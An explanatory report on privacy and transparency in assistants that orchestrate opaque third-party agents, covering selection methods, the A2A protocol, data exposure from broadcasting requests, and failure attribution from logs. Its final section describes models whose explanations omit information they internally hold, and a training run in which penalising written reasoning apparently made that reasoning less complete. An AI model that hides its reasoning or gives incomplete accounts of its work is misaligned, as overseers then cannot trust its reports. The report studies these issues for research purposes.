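# Privacy and transparency when a conversational assistant combines third-party agents it cannot inspect

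## What is an aggregated assistant, and what can it not see?

An aggregated assistant is a conversational assistant that calls several separately built agents or skills. The user holds one conversation, typed or spoken, while the assistant passes parts of the request to other programs, which may belong to other companies, and combines what they return. For example, a bank's assistant might take a customer's loan request, fetch her details from a database and send her application to a lender's system. The customer doesn't have to learn which system does what, but she also may not know who received her income figure or why her application was rejected, if it was.

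The design grew out of the limits of earlier assistants. *Explainable Composition of Aggregated Assistants* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2020) describes Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa as good at one-step tasks, such as setting an alarm, but weak at tasks where one step depends on the result of another. Longer tasks need more complicated programs, and the people who build and maintain assistants are often not specialists. One solution is to assemble an assistant from small ready-made units. By 2020, Amazon and IBM offered such units, called skills, and firms such as Blue Prism and Automation Anywhere offered small programs that each automate one repetitive office task. Assistants based on large language models, such as ChatGPT with its apps from other companies, have since adopted a similar design.

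### Skills, agents and the orchestrator

*A Conversational Digital Assistant for Intelligent Process Automation* (Rizk et al., 2020) introduced Verdi, a system from IBM's research division, as a tool for business users. Sreedharan and colleagues then formally defined its parts, and these definitions provide a precise vocabulary.

A *skill* is the smallest callable unit, which turns specified inputs into specified outputs. Formally, it is a list of pairs (*i*, {*o*}) and a number δ, where *i* is a set of inputs and {*o*} is the set of outcomes that may follow from them. A skill can need several pairs because different inputs can lead to different sets of outcomes. For example, a skill that submits credit card applications may return an acceptance, a rejection or a demand for further checks when given an applicant's details, but it returns the status of an application when given only the application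 number. The number δ caps how often the assistant may call the skill in one session, because some calls do damage when repeated, such as credit checks that can lower a person's score.

An *agent* is one or more skills plus the logic, usually code, that binds them together. In an earlier description of the framework, *A Unified Conversational Assistant Framework for Business Process Automation* (2020), an agent that only answers questions usually consists of a skill that works out what the user wants, one or more skills that query a service, and a skill that words the reply. Other agents also take actions, such as submitting an application.

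The *orchestrator* is the part of the assistant that decides which agents to call, in what order and with what data. Sreedharan and colleagues treat the whole assistant as a mapping from an event (normally a user's message) and a set of agents to a new event. Choosing that mapping is the orchestration problem, and most of the later discussion of privacy depends on how a given orchestrator solves it.

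Verdi also has a *shared memory*, a store of named facts and their values that all the assistant's agents and skills can access. If one skill gets the customer's account number, another can use it later without asking her again. This only works if the skills' developers use the same vocabulary, so that "income" means the same thing in each skill. But shared memory also gives components access to facts that the customer supplied for a different purpose.

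None of these definitions specifies who owns the parts, so an aggregated assistant can consist entirely of parts from one company. The difficulties in this report arise when an assistant includes a *third-party agent*, meaning an agent that someone other than the assistant's provider builds and runs. Products may call it an app, a plugin or an action.

The running example is the bank assistant of Sreedharan and colleagues. A customer asks for a loan, and the loan skill needs her account number, income, credit score, a valid identity document and the loan amount. The assistant gathers these by asking her questions, reading text from a scanned document and querying a database by email address or account number. It then calls the loan skill and reports the result. A planner, which is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, works out these steps, and a later section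 describes it. The steps are the same whether the bank or an outside lender operates the loan skill, but this section considers the outside lender.

### What "black box" means

An agent is a black box when the assistant's provider knows it only by its description, by what goes into it and by what comes back. Clarke, Peper and colleagues (2022), in *One Agent To Rule Them All*, turned this into a defined problem. They set out to put 19 publicly available agents, including Alexa and Google Assistant, behind a single interface, and most such agents are closed because their inner workings are valuable intellectual property. They therefore allowed their system only three kinds of information:

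- the user's request;
- a text that represents what each agent can do, either a description or a set of example questions;
- each agent's response to the request.

The task is then to find an agent *A* and a response *R* such that *R* resolves a request *Q*. This definition does not cover how *A* arrived at *R*. The descriptions of the agents also deserve some caution. Clarke and colleagues collected theirs from public product pages and feature documentation, which contain only what the agents' makers chose to publish.

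In the bank example, the orchestrator has only a short description of the loan skill, the five inputs it sent and the decision it received. It has no information about the model or rule that produced the decision. It cannot determine whether the lender's system kept the income figure in memory for later use, wrote it to a log, or forwarded the credit score to a subcontractor. Reading the reply more carefully would not help, because the lender can return the same reply whether it deletes the application at once or sells it.

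Even within one product, some agents may be open to inspection and others closed. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), Rachel Neriya Schifter of the data company Eon describes the company's assistant, in which a central agent picks a specialist, passes it the question and assembles the reply. About twenty specialists run in the same service as the central agent, where Eon's engineers can examine them. A few had to run outside it, and one kind of outside agent is entirely closed to Eon: a customer can plug in an agent that its own team wrote, "whose source we will never see".

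### Opacity by design

Eon connects its outside agents through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that treats closed agents as the normal case. Google launched it in April 2025. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a way for agents to collaborate even when they share no memory, tools or context. An early version of the standard, A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, lists "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles. Under this principle, agents share what they can do and exchange messages, but they need not reveal their reasoning, their plans or how their tools work.

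An A2A exchange starts with discovery, in which the client (the orchestrator, in this report's terms) fetches a remote agent's Agent Card, a machine-readable file that describes the agent. The client then authenticates itself and sends a message. The remote agent either replies directly or opens a task, which passes through defined states until it completes or fails. One state pauses the work until the client supplies more input, so the remote agent can request data that the first message did not contain.

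The Agent Card is the orchestrator's main source of information about a remote agent. In that early version of the specification, a card must give the agent's name, description, web address, version, capabilities, skills and accepted formats. The name of the organisation behind the agent is optional. The card has no field for how long the agent keeps data or which other companies it passes requests to. An operator could publish this information in the documentation that a card may link to, but the specification does not require it. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists the main fields of the current version, which cover much the same information.

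A standard that doesn't require looking inside agents helps protect trade secrets. A company that has spent money on an agent's prompts, tools and logic can charge for the agent's results without revealing how it produces them. Such a standard also helps with security. For example, one of Eon's outside agents holds credentials for live systems that the central assistant should not hold. Separation also lets each side change its software on its own schedule. Eon updates its data agent when the company's data model changes, whether or not the assistant is due for a release. Schifter reports several problems with A2A in practice but would choose it again.

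Caballar and Stryker, in *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, also count privacy as a benefit, because agents need not reveal their internal memory or proprietary logic. This is only partly true. A remote agent cannot read the orchestrator's memory and receives only what the orchestrator puts in a message, which is more private than a memory that every component can read. But once a message gives the lender the customer's income, opacity protects the lender, because neither the bank nor the customer can see how the lender handles that figure.

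Google handed the A2A protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and by November the stable version was 1.0.1, with 1.1 close to release. In August, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced that the project had joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs. It counted more than 150 organisations as backers and reported that the cloud platforms of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had built-in support. Actual use seems more limited. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, writes that usage remains low and that even advanced multi-agent work still takes place on a single machine, and Rijo's article puts the number of adopters at five of 22 AI firms. Organisations and platforms can support a standard long before it carries much traffic, so A2A is better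 evidence of how the industry means to connect agents than of where users' data goes today.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a companion to A2A, is a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data sources. Schifter distinguishes the two by who interprets the data. An MCP server returns database rows for the caller to interpret, whereas an A2A agent interprets the data itself and returns an answer.

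### Two separate problems for the user

When an agent is closed, the user can't see where her data went or how her answer was produced. These two problems are easy to confuse, but solving one may not help with the other. The loan applicant could have a complete list of the companies that received her details and still not know why the lender refused her. She could also get a good explanation of the refusal, such as "your credit score is too low", without learning who else now has the score.

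*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that users may know only their own orchestrator and none of the agents behind it, while those agents may not know who the user is. This creates an "accountability vacuum", in which it is hard to establish which agent acted and for whom. Whether a remote agent learns the user's identity can depend on an engineering decision that the user never hears about. Eon, for example, writes the user's identity into an identifier that travels with each request, because the right answer to some questions depends on who is asking. The problem can also arise without a remote company. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) looks at an agent that people can host themselves. In one of its examples, a user who asks for a summary of recent messages may expect the agent to read a few of them, but it may read several channels,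 consult a connected account and store new information for later sessions. The available controls do more to help an operator configure the system than to help an ordinary user find out what it accessed.

Users also can't see where an answer came from. In the bank example, the assistant makes and discards several plans in the background, but the customer sees only a couple of exchanges in which it asks for information, and then the loan result. Sreedharan and colleagues call the effect "quite unsettling". The orchestrator in their example at least has a record of its own steps, but it has no record of what happened inside the loan skill.

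The principle of *data minimisation* helps distinguish a transfer of data that is wrong from one that is merely hidden. It says that a recipient should get only the data its task needs, and it is one of the basic rules of European data protection law. The bank's database skill can find a customer's record from an email address or an account number, so an orchestrator that sent it the whole conversation, including her income and the size of the loan, would break the principle even if the database were perfectly secure. The assistant is also a recipient. *PromptPET* (2026) cites measurements in which users' interactions reached third-party services even where the language model was only mediating between the user and another party and had no functional need for the data.

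*Contextual integrity* is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of its context. Whether a flow fits those norms depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A flow can be wrong even if the information isn't secret. In *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, several participants chose not to look at their agent's private records, out of something like respect. But one participant stepped in as soon as her agent mentioned her occupation in a public forum. She didn't mind the agent knowing her occupation, but she objected to it sharing that information with a new audience.

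The two tests can give different results for the same transfer. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that an assistant might offer the customer a credit card once her loan application is complete. Suppose the assistant fills in the card application with the income figure already in shared memory. The card issuer presumably needs that figure, so the transfer satisfies data minimisation. But the customer gave the figure to get a loan, and whether the assistant may share it with a card issuer depends on the terms on which she gave it. A list of the card skill's required inputs does not include those terms.

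## How does the assistant choose an agent, and who sees the request?

When a customer asks her bank's assistant for a loan, her request may go to one lender or to every lender connected to the assistant, depending on when the orchestrator chooses an agent. In *selection before sending*, the orchestrator compares the request with the information it has about each agent, then sends the request only to the agent it picks. In *selection after answering*, it sends the request to all the agents and picks among their replies.

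Researchers use several names for these patterns. Sreedharan and colleagues call them "apriori" and "posterior", while Clarke and colleagues call them question agent pairing and question response pairing. A survey of methods for choosing among language models, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), uses the terms "pre-generation" and "post-generation" routing.

The user can't easily tell whether the assistant asked one agent or several, because she gets one answer either way. *One Agent Too Many* (Clarke, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) describes a voice prototype that sends each question to four assistants at once and plays only the best-ranked reply. The other three also receive her question, but she never hears from them.

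Designers have mostly compared the patterns on engineering grounds. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, choosing an agent first uses fewer resources, but the whole assistant depends on how accurate that choice is. Querying every agent takes more time and computing power, but lets developers design agents with less regard to how the orchestrator works.

### Verdi's S3 orchestrator

IBM's Verdi has an orchestrator called S3, after its three stages of scoring, selecting and sequencing. It uses selection after answering, and it handles an event, such as a loan request, as follows:

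1. **Broadcast.** The orchestrator sends the event to every agent and asks for a *preview*, which is the agent's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that it can do something useful with the event.
2. **Score.** A scoring function makes the estimates comparable. By default it leaves them unchanged, but it can also rescale them or favour an agent that is already in the middle of a conversation. An agent with no preview function scores zero.
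3. **Select.** The orchestrator drops every agent whose score falls below a threshold and keeps at most *k* of the rest, starting from the highest score.
4. **Sequence.** It puts the chosen agents in order, since one agent may need another's result. Simple hand-written rules do this.
5. **Execute.** The chosen agents run in that order.

*A Unified Conversational Assistant Framework for Business Process Automation*, the earlier description of Verdi, describes sequencing as the last stage, which only sets the order in which the user sees the replies. Sreedharan and colleagues also propose replacing the selecting and sequencing stages with a planner.

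A preview must have no side effects, because the orchestrator will not select most of the agents it asks. If a loan agent submitted an application while estimating whether it could help, the customer might have applications she never wanted. Some agents therefore can't offer a preview. An agent that runs a credit check, for example, may have no preview function, so any threshold above zero excludes it. Rizk et al. suggest combining the two patterns, so that an orchestrator that keeps track of the conversation can use other information to choose agents without a preview.

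The rule against side effects protects databases, applications and credit scores, but it does not limit what an agent learns. An agent must receive the event to estimate whether it can help. If another company operates the agent, asking for this preview discloses the request to that company, even if the estimate is zero and the agent never runs. This is an inference from S3's design, not a finding of the Verdi papers, whose example assistants ran in a sandbox.

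The loan assistant in *A Unified Conversational Assistant Framework for Business Process Automation* has five agents, which query data, apply business rules, draw charts, send alerts and read documents. In a sample conversation, a loan officer types in an applicant's credit score and then her salary. The business-rules agent needs both figures, but S3 forwards each message to all five agents, including the one that draws charts.

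The agents may also receive more than the latest message. In the same framework, they take the current context, meaning the system's state so far, as input along with the user's words. Some orchestrators store this state centrally, while others pass it back and forth with the agents. Passing it around takes more resources as the number of facts grows, so designers tend to keep that number small, which incidentally supports data minimisation.

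The framework also leaves access control to the agents. If an employee tries to approve a travel request without the authority to do so, the orchestrator still forwards the message to every agent and relies on the relevant one to decline. This can work inside one company. With third-party agents, it would mean trusting each recipient to enforce the limits on its own access after it has received the data.

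Sreedharan and colleagues note that S3 also works only if agents' estimates of their own chances of success are calibrated, so that an agent reporting 0.8 succeeds about 80% of the time. They suggest learning a correction from past previews. An outside company that earns money whenever the orchestrator selects its agent would have a reason to report high estimates, so the correction would matter more for third-party agents than for in-house ones.

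### What a broadcast buys

Clarke and colleagues compared the two patterns on their 19 commercial agents. Crowd workers wrote 5,550 requests across 37 domains, such as weather, directions and flight information. The researchers sent every request to every agent and collected 105,450 replies. Five workers judged the replies to each request, and a reply counted as correct if at least three chose it.

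The researchers used 3,700 of the requests to train their selection methods and 1,850 to test them. For 664 of the test requests, no agent gave a reply that enough workers accepted, so the accuracy figures cover only the remaining 1,186.

The best method for choosing an agent before sending the request was RoBERTa, a language model trained on examples of requests that each agent could answer. Another method compared the request with each agent's published description. To choose after the agents had answered, the researchers built MARS, a model that reads a question and a reply together and scores how well the reply resolves the question. Matching on topic alone is not enough, because "Weather information is currently unavailable" is about the weather but doesn't help someone who asked for the forecast.

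| Method, with 19 agents | Agents that receive each request | Accuracy | Deliveries per resolved request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one agent by example requests (RoBERTa) | 1 | 61.88% | 1.6 |
| Choose one agent by description | 1 | 43.59% | 2.3 |
| Always use the best single agent (Google Assistant) | 1 | 48.06% | 2.1 |
| Ask all agents, rank replies by keywords | 19 | 59.94% | 31.7 |
| Ask all agents, rank replies with MARS | 19 | 83.55% | 22.7 |

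MARS's lead over the best single agent is 32% in the paper's text but about 35.5 percentage points in its results table.

The study did not measure privacy. The last column, calculated from its results, is the number of agents that receive each request divided by the accuracy. For every hundred requests, asking all the agents and ranking with MARS resolves about 22 more than choosing one agent with RoBERTa, but it makes 1,800 more deliveries, or about 83 for each extra request resolved. If the count includes requests that no agent could answer, asking all the agents makes about 35 deliveries per resolved request, compared with 2.5 for choosing one first.

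A count of deliveries gives equal weight to all recipients and requests, although sending a question about the time to 19 companies may matter less than sending a medical question to one. But the count does show how many parties could keep a copy, and an assistant's operator can calculate it without the agents' cooperation.

Clarke and colleagues give two reasons why choosing an agent before seeing the replies went wrong. Agents' abilities overlap, so a selector may learn that both Alexa and Google Assistant handle weather but not which will answer a particular question better. Agents also fail on variations of tasks they normally handle. For example, Alexa could answer weather questions but failed on one about humidity. A selector that reads the replies can catch such failures.

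Broadcasting helped much more in some domains than in others. MARS reached 97% on travel suggestions, compared with 57% for RoBERTa, and 78% on directions, compared with 44%. On questions about the time, it reached 81%, compared with 76%. An assistant could therefore broadcast only in domains where this helps a lot, and send questions about the time to a single agent. The study did not test this approach.

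With only the four largest agents, choosing first reached 69.03% accuracy and MARS reached 79.70%. With all 19, choosing first did worse and MARS did better. Broadcasting therefore becomes more attractive for accuracy as agents are added, but each new agent is another recipient of every request. The paper lists the drawbacks of broadcasting as network traffic, computing power and the delay of waiting for the slowest agent.

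### Does the gap persist with language models?

These results are dated because the agents were voice assistants from before ChatGPT. More recent studies compare similar choices among language models and agents built on them.

The nearest modern counterpart is the system in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), which answers questions that require finding the right files in a large collection. A main agent works with helpers, each responsible for part of the collection. In one version, the main agent assigns each task to a specific helper by name. In the other, it posts a request on a shared board, where every helper reads it and decides whether to respond.

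The shared board did better, averaging 28.53% against 24.01% across three benchmarks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 31.43% against 27.63% with Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. It took about as long but cost 1.8 times as much per question. The gap of around four points is much smaller than the 22 points in the older study, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Some of the gain may come from getting more help rather than choosing better helpers, because the main agent can combine several replies. In one example, three of eight helpers replied, and their answers together covered all the files needed. The helpers all belonged to one system, so the broadcast revealed nothing to outsiders.

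Most other recent work studies *routers*, programs that choose a language model for each query. It usually compares them with an *oracle*, an imaginary selector that picks a correct answer whenever any model gives one. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Even the best versions scored 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the oracle, and the top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. The routers had mostly learned which models are strong overall and were poor at predicting which model would succeed on a particular hard query.

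Lu and colleagues increased the training data from about 23,000 to 302,000 queries, used a larger model to read the queries, and tuned it for the task, but accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average, leaving the routers about 13 points below the oracle. They suggest that routers may need information beyond the query, such as part of each model's attempt at an answer. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a test with 33 models and 21 datasets, also found a large gap to the oracle and found that several recent routers, including widely used commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

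However, a selector that reads the replies can still pick a wrong answer. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) tested eight small models on four benchmarks. The best router that read only the query recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the possible gain over always using the best single model. The paper also tested a verifier that reads all eight answers. On a set of science questions, the verifier reached 89.3%, the best result of any usable method, compared with 88.7% for the best query-only router. The verifier failed on the other benchmarks.

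These studies support the older result that a request often doesn't reveal which agent will succeed, but they give weaker support to its other claim, that reading all the replies solves the problem. In the 2022 experiment, too, ranking the replies by keywords did slightly worse than using RoBERTa to choose an agent beforehand. To justify broadcasting requests, an operator would need to show that its own selector can recognise a good reply.

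The evidence may also understate the case for choosing an agent first, because it comes from language models, almost any of which will attempt almost any test question. Third-party agents often have separate functions and data, so an orchestrator can send a request for a bank balance to the bank without comparing 19 replies. The choice is hardest among close competitors, such as several lenders or travel agents, and these may be the agents a customer would most want to choose between herself.

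### Ways to send less

An orchestrator can avoid sending the user's words to unselected agents by choosing agents from their published descriptions. *AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 9,759 real agents from sources such as OpenAI's GPT Store and Google Cloud Marketplace. The researchers ran candidate agents on tasks and used a language model to judge the results. In a check of 500 cases, the model agreed with human judges about 97% of the time.

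Descriptions were a poor guide to which agents would succeed. For specific tasks, only about 38% of the agents in the best search method's top five had succeeded. For broader goals, the best figure was about 23%. The true shares may be higher, because Wu and colleagues ran only 20 candidates per task and other agents might also have succeeded. Adding usage examples to the descriptions improved most methods, which fits the older experiment, where choosing by example requests worked much better than choosing by description. Developers could write such examples without using customer data.

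The orchestrator can also test agents with made-up queries. Wu and colleagues had a language model write test queries, ran the candidate agents on them, and used the responses to revise the ranking. The gains were small, although Wu and colleagues call them substantial. On a 100-point measure of how close the top five came to the ideal order, three ranking methods gained less than one point each, and a fourth, which used GPT-5.2, lost 1.65. A test query written for a particular customer's task can also give agents some idea of what she wants, even if it contains none of her details.

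A third approach is to predict the replies before choosing an agent. *Lookahead Routing for Large Language Models* (2025) trains a small model to estimate features of each language model's reply without calling that model. This method consistently beat traditional routers, and the unselected models never receive the request. Applying it to third-party agents would probably require a record of past exchanges with each agent, so it would suit established agents better than new ones.

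Consulting a shortlist of agents is a compromise between choosing one before consulting any and consulting them all. *A Bandit Approach to Posterior Dialog Orchestration Under a Budget* (Upadhyay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for a company assistant with nine skills in areas such as payroll, travel and health benefits. The method reads the query, decides which skills to consult, and makes its final choice using the intent and confidence that those skills report. It outperformed a similar method that used the query alone while consulting as few as two of the nine skills. When the researchers simulated skills that change over time, it had to consult about three to do so.

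The limit was meant to save computation, but it also reduces the number of recipients from nine to two or three. The method has a privacy drawback, because it learns by sometimes consulting skills whose usefulness is still uncertain. An assistant that used it with third-party agents would send some customers' requests to companies partly to test whether their agents are useful.

In a *cascade*, the orchestrator consults agents one at a time and moves on only if a reply seems poor. If it could always recognise a bad reply, about 62% of the answerable requests in Clarke and colleagues' test would stop at the first agent. But if it mistakenly rejected a good reply, it would send the request to another company for no benefit, and the verifier's failures in Shihab and colleagues' study suggest that such mistakes could be common.

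Finally, the orchestrator can ask many agents but reveal less to each. In the shared-board system of Salemi and colleagues, the main agent writes its own request describing the data it needs, so helpers need not see the user's exact question. A bank's assistant could ask lenders whether they handle personal loans of a certain size, then send the customer's income and credit score only to the lender it selects.

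Such a redacted preview works best when the agent can judge whether it can help without seeing the private details. In one request in the 2022 dataset, the user gives a date of birth and asks how old they will be on a certain date. Alexa could not answer it, but another assistant, Houndify, could. An orchestrator could replace the real date of birth with an invented one, see which agents calculate correctly, and then send the real date only to the agent it selects, which would take a second call. A loan request is harder to disguise, because a lender may need a customer's real income to decide whether to consider her at all.

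## Why is it hard to tell how the answer was put together?

Even a customer who knows which lenders received her request may not know how the orchestrator turned their replies into the single answer she sees. It may have ranked the replies by scores that weren't comparable, changed its plan partway through, merged several replies into one paragraph, or relied on an agent that passed the question to another company.

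### From several replies to one answer

An orchestrator that ranks agents by their own estimates of success can show the customer the winning score, but the score explains little if some agents' estimates are more optimistic than others'. *One Agent Too Many*, Clarke and colleagues' study of the voice prototype described earlier, gives an idea of how much agents can differ. Alexa attempted more answers than Houndify, another voice assistant, but gave the best one less often. Alexa gave a non-answer, such as "I'm not sure", to 30% of the 320 requests, and Houndify did so for 56%. When crowd workers picked the best of the four assistants' replies to each request, they chose Alexa's 11% of the time and Houndify's 18%.

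These assistants did not report numerical confidence scores, but similar habits would make such scores hard to compare. Even an accurate record that lender A scored 0.8 and lender B scored 0.7 might therefore not show that A was the better choice.

The assistant's plans are also hidden from the user. In the bank example of Sreedharan and colleagues, the planner's first plan is to complete the loan request in a single step. That attempt fails because several pieces of information must be collected, and the planner makes a new plan after each failure. The assistant stops using a skill to obtain a fact after too many failures, and it drops calls that prove impossible, such as asking the customer for something she can't supply in conversation. The final plan depends on failed attempts that she never saw. The assistant might ask for her account number only because another way of finding her record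 had failed.

Some newer systems also change which agents take part. Captain-Agent, one of the systems studied in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), assembles a new team of agents for each task. An explanation of how such a system handled one request may not apply to the next.

Developers can make some of this visible. Megagon Labs' *Making Agent Planning Transparent* describes L.A.K.E., a system that turns a question into a series of operations on several data sources. It displays these operations as a graph that records where each step's information came from. A bank could show its customer a similar graph, but a lender's agent that the bank could not inspect would appear as a single box.

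The voice prototype played one assistant's reply, so its operator could name the source of the whole answer. That is harder with a language model, which reads all the replies in its shared context and writes a new text. Suppose one lender returns an interest rate, another returns a fee, and the assistant tells the customer that a loan would cost her about $2,300 over three years. Neither lender supplied that figure, and it might combine one lender's rate with the other's fee, which would describe a loan that nobody offers. A list of the agents consulted would not reveal the mistake. Text from one agent can also change how the model treats text from another, which a later section covers.

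Blending replies has benefits, though. In the shared-board system, for example, several helpers each supplied part of what a question required. If every answer had to come from one agent, its source would be clear, but the assistant could not combine partial answers in this way. Labelling each claim with its source would allow blending and keep the sources clear, provided the labels stay correct when the model rewrites the text.

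A third-party agent may call other agents. The A2A protocol lets it keep these calls private, so the orchestrator's log shows one call and one reply however many programs produced the answer. Hidden calls can also make evidence look stronger than it is. If two loan-comparison agents recommend the same lender, the customer may take this as independent confirmation, although both agents may have consulted the same service.

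### The case for one voice

Hiding the agents also makes an assistant easier to use. *One Agent Too Many* compared two voice prototypes built on the same four assistants: Alexa, Google Assistant, Houndify and Adasa, an assistant for drivers. One prototype, called One For All, sent each question to all four and played the best-ranked reply. The other, Agent Select, sent each question only to the assistant the user had clicked on beforehand. Nineteen people from a computer science department used both prototypes. They asked at least one question in each of ten domains, such as weather, flights and car features, and judged whether each answer was correct.

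One For All scored 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, compared with 56 for Agent Select. Participants judged 71% of One For All's answers correct, compared with 57% of Agent Select's. On a ten-point scale of usefulness, they rated having the system choose at 7.68 and choosing for themselves at 4.5. One participant found choosing hard because "I don't know what each assistant is capable of". Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people reported more confusion when several chatbots took part in a conversation.

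The participants had little basis for choosing, since none of them knew Adasa and only one knew Houndify. They all used One For All first, so tiredness or the comparison with an easier system may have lowered the scores for Agent Select. Ford sponsored the study and employed two of its six authors.

The sample questions were about topics such as the weather, share prices and restaurants, and none required participants to disclose their income. The questionnaire covered usefulness and satisfaction, but not whether participants minded four companies receiving their questions. The results therefore support letting the system choose an agent, but provide little evidence about whether it should hide that choice. The study did not include a prototype that chose automatically and then named the agent it had used, which might keep most of the convenience.

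Letting the system choose lowered answer quality only slightly. In a separate test, crowd workers rated replies acceptable or better 87.2% of the time when One For All selected them, compared with 87.9% when human judges did.

But when the system did choose badly, the user had no way to notice. One request was "Can you explain LKA?", where LKA is a feature that helps keep a car in its lane. Adasa explained it correctly, and the other three assistants gave non-answers. One For All selected Houndify's "Didn't get that". A driver who heard this would conclude that the assistant couldn't help, even though One For All had already received the right answer. With Agent Select, the driver could have tried Adasa next. The researchers found seven very similar cases among the 320 requests.

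A single voice also prevents people from learning which agents to trust. Clarke and colleagues note that experienced users of several assistants gradually learn what each can do, which is impossible if every answer seems to come from the same place. Errors are also harder to correct, because a customer who gets the wrong loan terms doesn't know whether to complain to the bank or the lender. For users who want some choice, Clarke and colleagues suggest a list of preferences that sends certain kinds of task to an agent the user has picked. This would give users back some control without making them decide for every question.

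### Are logs enough?

An orchestrator could log every message so that someone could trace the answer later. Research on *failure attribution* tests a version of this idea by checking whether a person or a model can read the log of a multi-agent run and find which agent and step caused a wrong answer.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 systems. In this benchmark, an error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the benchmark uses the earliest one. Three experts labelled the failures by hand. This took about 84 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

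The researchers then gave the task to GPT-4o. Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for finding the right agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and going through the log step by step worked best for finding the right step, with 14.2% accuracy. The paper's abstract attributes both figures to a single best method, but its results table shows that they come from these two methods. The whole-log method found the right step about 9% of the time, less often than random guessing would have (about 12%). On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

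Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Who&When. On short logs, which average nine steps, GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step 52% of the time. On long logs, which average 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 found the right step 39% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 found the right agent 82% of the time. The percentages imply that there were only 28 long logs, so each counts for 3.6 points. Even so, the improvement suggests that the weak results of 2025 were partly due to the limits of the models used to read the logs.

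Tracing a failure to its source also depends on what the logs contain. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures could not be reliably attributed from outputs alone, and a better model can't recover information that nobody recorded. Their new benchmark, TraceElephant, covers 220 failures from three systems, and its logs also include each component's full input and the system's settings, design and code. The table shows how accuracy changed with the material given to the investigating model, when the model also had the correct answer to the task.

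| Material available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system details | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and system details | 66% | 30% |
| All of these, plus the ability to re-run steps | 67% | 33% |

Newer models would probably score higher in every row, but the differences between rows are relevant to aggregated assistants. A bank's orchestrator can log its exchanges with a lender's agent but not the agent's instructions, settings or tools, so the bank has more than the agent's outputs but less than its full inputs.

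Re-running steps helps developers debug their own systems, but doing this with someone else's system would disclose more data. Chen and colleagues could repeat a step freely because they ran all three systems themselves. To test whether a lender's agent caused an error, the bank would have to send the customer's details to the lender again, which might trigger another credit check.

A customer who wonders whether a refusal was justified is also unlikely to know the correct answer. Without it, accuracy with the full logs fell from 66% to 59% for identifying the agent and from 30% to 26% for identifying the step.

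Early mistakes can be especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialist agents. When the decisive error came in the first third of a run, the investigating model found the right step 8% of the time, compared with 52% when the error came in the last third. Early errors, such as dividing up a task badly or giving part of it to the wrong agent, may show no effect until much later. In an aggregated assistant, these early decisions also determine who receives the user's data.

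Even a complete log may not show who is responsible. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. Zhang and colleagues' definition assigns the error to the agent that invented the fact, because correcting that step would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues instead assign it to the checker, because the run could still have recovered until the check failed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps in one failed run may each count as decisive. If a bank and a lender both made mistakes, the log could show what happened, but they would still need a rule for assigning blame.

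Logs are more reliable for finding patterns. Zhang and colleagues found that all their methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures across a set of logs, even though they were often wrong about individual cases. This could help a bank decide whether to keep using a lender's agent, but it would be little help to a customer with one refused application.

### The assistant's own account

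Most users will never read a log. They are more likely to ask the assistant how it reached its answer, and a language model will usually give a fluent explanation. But that explanation is newly generated text and can leave out information the model has.

Zheng and colleagues found an example of this in small open models. When they asked Qwen 7B which step had caused a failure, it was right on at most 14% of short logs, whichever of three ways they asked. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to find the faulty step from Qwen 7B's internal activity, and it was right 48% of the time. The probe had learned from labelled failures, which may account for some of its advantage. But the model's own accuracy rose to 30% when the researchers strengthened the connection between the parts that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the answer, so the model had evidently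 held some information that it was not using in its answers.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less complete. Google reported a case of this in October 2026, the same month that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's safety work on a new model. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

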